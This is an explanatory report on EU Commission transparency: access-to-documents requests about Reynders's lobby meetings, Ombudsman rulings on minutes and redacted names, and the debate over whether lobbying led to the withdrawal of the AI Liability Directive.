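On 27 June 2024 Emma du Chatinier, a journalist at Follow the Money, asked DG JUST for the minutes and briefing notes of four meetings between Reynders's office and Amazon. None of these is among the 21 meetings already counted, so the known total, which is still partial, rises to 25 meetings with seven organisations.

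| Date | Published subject | Attended for Reynders's office | Papers released, judging by file names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2020 | General presentation of activities on the group | Reynders, Tuts, Busa | Briefing |
| 14 September 2021 | Consumer protection: online subscriptions and fake reviews | Perignon | Flash report and one other paper |
| 25 November 2021 | The product safety pledge and its future extension (with other parties) | Reynders | Flash report and a cabinet file |
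| 7 March 2023 | Data protection and consumers' protection | Reynders, Busa | Cabinet file |

None of the four subjects mentions liability or AI. The closest is the product safety pledge, which counts as a "related matter". It is a voluntary promise by online marketplaces to take dangerous goods off sale. The round table on the pledge took place during the Commission's public consultation on liability, and a marketplace that sells defective goods has an obvious interest in product liability.

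DG JUST did not start counting the time it had to reply until it had a postal address, because the request had come by email. Requests through the Commission's online portal do not need one. Once du Chatinier supplied an address, DG JUST had 15 working days to reply, until 18 July. It extended the deadline to 8 August, saying that several units held the papers. It missed that deadline and, after two more holding messages, sent a reply letter and six papers.

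The file names do not mention liability either, so the only way to find out whether it came up is to read the files. Anyone can open them on AsktheEU, and the flash report on the November 2021 round table is the one to read first.

The names also suggest that two of the meetings left no record of what was said. The only paper on the February 2020 meeting is a briefing. The paper on the March 2023 meeting is probably a briefing too, because its name follows the same pattern as the cabinet's file for the round table, which has a separate flash report. A briefing shows what officials expected Amazon to raise, but not what it did raise. This is unfortunate because the March 2023 meeting is the only one of the four held after the Commission published the liability proposals.

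The flash report on the September 2021 meeting has a 2024 number in Ares, the Commission's document register. Officials may have registered the report three years late, only when a journalist asked for it. Or the number may belong to the redacted copy they made for the reply.

### Whether requests have become faster

A later request to the same department took longer. On 26 May 2025 Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, asked for papers on 17 meetings between technology companies or their associations and the cabinet of Michael McGrath, Reynders's successor. DG JUST extended the first deadline from 18 June to 9 July, then missed it. On 9 October Hoedeman asked for an internal review by the Commission's Secretariat-General, which extended its deadline from 30 October to 20 November and also missed it. Hoedeman received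 19 files at least six months after his original request.

The comparison is not quite fair, because du Chatinier had asked for minutes and briefings on four meetings, while Hoedeman also wanted the agendas and all the correspondence on 17. But DG JUST was late with other requests too. Vranken (2022), who filed *Meetings with Amazon*, was still waiting months after the extended deadline of 2 February 2023. DG JUST also missed the extended deadline for Hoedeman's second request, *Digital Fairness Act* (2025). According to The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays*, complaints about access to documents remain high, and the office of the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, has said that the 2001 law itself may need to be reviewed.

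A request is therefore best limited to the meetings that matter most. Splitting one huge request into several small ones does not help, because the EU's General Court has ruled that applicants cannot avoid the rules on very large requests this way.

### Contacts that the list leaves out

Vranken's request shows how much contact takes place below cabinet level. Vranken asked for everything DG JUST held on its dealings with Amazon since January 2021, and the department released 38 files in three batches. They include reports on a meeting between Amazon and two of the department's units on 15 March 2022, and on meetings in July and October that year. None of these dates matches any of the four cabinet meetings in du Chatinier's request.

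The files also include emails and papers on how customers cancel an Amazon Prime subscription. Some of these papers are marked confidential and were apparently written by Amazon. Reynders's list does not record letters, emails or position papers, even influential ones.

The list also omits public events. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024), which replaced the 2014 rules, says that information about them is already public. This is true of the programme and the speeches, but not of a conversation in the corridor afterwards, which counts as a spontaneous encounter and stays off the list under both the old and new rules.

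### Meetings without minutes

The Ombudsman looked into missing minutes in case 204/2024/MIG. A journalist had asked the Commission for papers on many lobby meetings in 2023 and found no minutes for 15 of them. In January 2024 the journalist complained that the Commission was not keeping proper records and that this made it impossible to see how lobbyists might have influenced its decisions.

In its written reply, the European Commission said that it had no legal duty to take minutes. The Secretary-General, its most senior official, had recommended them in a note to the heads of cabinet on 27 January 2021, but a recommendation did not bind anyone. The Commission then accounted for the 15 meetings:

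- two had never taken place;
- it had already released minutes of three;
- it found minutes of another three while preparing its reply to the Ombudsman;
- it had written no minutes of the remaining seven, because the preparatory papers said enough or because the lobbyists had simply presented their views.

According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s record keeping in relation to meetings*, the Commission had "credibly explained" that it held other records of those seven. The journalist did not answer two invitations to comment, and the Ombudsman closed the case on 20 November 2024 without finding fault.

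Seven out of 13 real meetings is not a representative figure, because the journalist had picked out the problem cases from well over 100 meetings. The Commission says it held papers on the vast majority of those. The excuse about preparatory papers is still weak, because a paper written in advance cannot record an unexpected argument or show whether the commissioner agreed with it.

Anyone checking Reynders's meetings may be wrongly told that no minutes exist. In this case, the Commission's second search, after the journalist appealed, found six more documents, and the three further sets of minutes came to light only after the Ombudsman stepped in. The list can also contain meetings that never happened, so even a clear entry needs some confirmation.

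Reynders discussed AI with Microsoft in January 2020 and with BusinessEurope in October 2020, before the Commission recommended, in the Secretary-General's note, that its cabinets keep minutes. A request about either meeting should therefore also ask for briefings, emails and follow-up letters. Microsoft's meeting on AI in August 2023 came after the note, so minutes are more likely to exist.

### Withheld names and the rules of December 2024

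Papers released on request usually have the lobbyists' names blacked out. Case 2186/2024/KR was about a meeting on 19 June 2024 between the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, and two members of the Hungarian commissioner's cabinet. A journalist wanted to know whether a particular former public office holder had attended for the institute. The Commission released the meeting report without the names of the institute's representatives and would neither confirm nor deny that person's attendance.

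The journalist argued that people who lobby for a living should not be able to use data protection to stay anonymous. The Commission replied that EU law requires an applicant to show a specific public need for personal data, and that former office-holders working for a private body no longer act in a public capacity. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to disclose personal data*, dated 18 February 2025, accepted the refusal as reasonable but suggested that the Commission ask lobbyists for their consent when someone requests their names.

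The European Commission declined. Its new rules, adopted on 4 December 2024, say that the names of people representing an organisation "shall not be made public", so it saw no point in asking them. The new rules are less transparent than the 2014 rules, which allowed publication with consent.

In other respects the new rules are much stricter. Commissioners have two weeks to publish minutes of every meeting that they or their cabinets hold with lobby groups. The minutes must give the main points, the positions expressed and any conclusions. A parallel decision extends these duties to all Commission managers, which closes part of the gap in coverage below director-general.

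These rules do not cover Reynders's term. They apply from 1 January 2025, and the Commission has said that they work only "on a going-forward basis". The previous test still applies, case by case, to names in older papers, and the Commission accepts that it could ask for consent as part of that test. A researcher who needs to know who spoke for a company in 2022 can still ask for the name, but has to explain why the public needs it.

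### Whether lobbying killed the AI Liability Directive

Many people suspect that lobbyists persuaded the Commission to drop the AILD. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member of the European Parliament who led its work on the proposal as rapporteur, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would lead to a "Wild West approach to AI liability that only benefits big tech", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. His accusation carries some weight because he belongs to the same political family as Commission President von der Leyen, but even if big tech benefits from the withdrawal, that doesn't show that lobbying caused it.

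The Commission's official reason for the withdrawal was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner responsible for relations with Parliament and the member states, told reporters that some files on the withdrawal list had been stuck for years, LexisNexis reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that the Commission had given in to American pressure. She said that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*) and that the AI Act should be fully in force before anyone rewrote the liability rules (IPWatchdog, 2025, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*). Her objection about member states is strange, since every directive leaves them some room in how they apply it, and the Commission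 knew that when it chose to propose one.

There is good evidence that governments were unenthusiastic. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) collects written comments from 14 member states, dated 17 October 2024, when Reynders was still in office. France asked the Council not to resume the talks and recalled that most member states had expressed major reservations at a meeting on 17 May. France opposed the proposal, so its count deserves some caution, but Sweden, which wanted the presumptions removed, also wrote that several governments had objected. Finland "strongly" opposed court-ordered disclosure before a lawsuit begins.

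Some of the sharpest criticism was that the AILD would do too little for victims. Austria called the relief minimal, and Belgium thought special rules for AI inside the PLD would have worked better. The Netherlands supported the aim but believed the conditions in Article 4 would make it harder for Dutch claimants to win. It gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair, either because the AI failed to recognise the chair or because the AI recognised it but the steering failed. The family would have to prove that the AI was at fault before the presumption could help them, which an ordinary family cannot do.

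Other governments were more open to the idea. Croatia accepted the presumption as it stood. Italy and Lithuania would have kept it with changes, and Denmark wanted the directive limited to high-risk systems. Latvia suggested considering strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits. Poland worried about people harmed by lower-risk systems. Czechia said it was hard to judge the rules without any experience of such cases, and Portugal had no comment yet on the presumption.

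So the Commission's reason had some basis. The doubts had been written down four months before the withdrawal, and many of them were very different from industry's demands. Parliament was also divided. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported a lively disagreement in its internal market committee on 28 January 2025, two weeks before the announcement. Industry opposition cannot fully explain the withdrawal either, because some of the same groups unsuccessfully opposed the PLD.

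Still, the judgement of "no foreseeable agreement" came when talks had barely restarted after the wait for the AI Act. The Netherlands had proposed workshops on concrete cases to simplify the text, and a simpler text might have won more support. Lobbying could also have worked through national governments, which would not appear in any commissioner's list of meetings.

The suspicion has persisted because the announcement came just after the AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concludes that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. This conclusion fits the evidence best. Weak support made the AILD easy to drop, and outside pressure may have affected when the Commission dropped it.

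Better evidence may exist in the Commission's own files. Tiemo Wölken, a German centre-left member of Parliament, asked for the papers on the withdrawal, noting that it followed a meeting between von der Leyen and Vance at the summit. Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive* reports that he announced legal action in July 2025 after his requests went unanswered. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation* records a case, probably part of the same dispute, filed at the General Court on 26 September 2025 over papers on a patents proposal that the Commission withdrew at the same time. Dated drafts of the withdrawal list would show whether the AILD was on it before the Paris meeting.

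Reynders's list stops ten weeks before the announcement, so it cannot settle the question. The lists to check for those weeks are McGrath's, Virkkunen's and von der Leyen's. One lead comes from Hoedeman's request, which cites a meeting between IBM and McGrath's cabinet on 29 January 2025, 13 days before the announcement, on a subject that included AI. The entry does not mention liability, but the rules on compulsory minutes applied by then, so there should be a published record of what IBM said.

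### Attempts to bring the rules back

When the Commission announced the withdrawal, it left open the possibility of a new proposal or a different approach, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. IPWatchdog reported that the internal market committee voted within days to continue working on AI liability, although the same committee has also called the directive premature. Neither the vote nor resistance from some governments changed the outcome.

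The argument resumed in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) caused trouble. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian centre-left member of Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European law. One difficulty they discussed was how to divide responsibility among the many companies that build, adapt and run an AI system.

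Other members called for the AILD's revival in a written question, but the Commission defended its decision, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 26 October that Parliament remained split, including among the centrist parties that support von der Leyen. A Green member mocked the idea that liability rules hold back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." At that point, supporters were still arguing for a new proposal, and the Commission had shown no sign of offering one.
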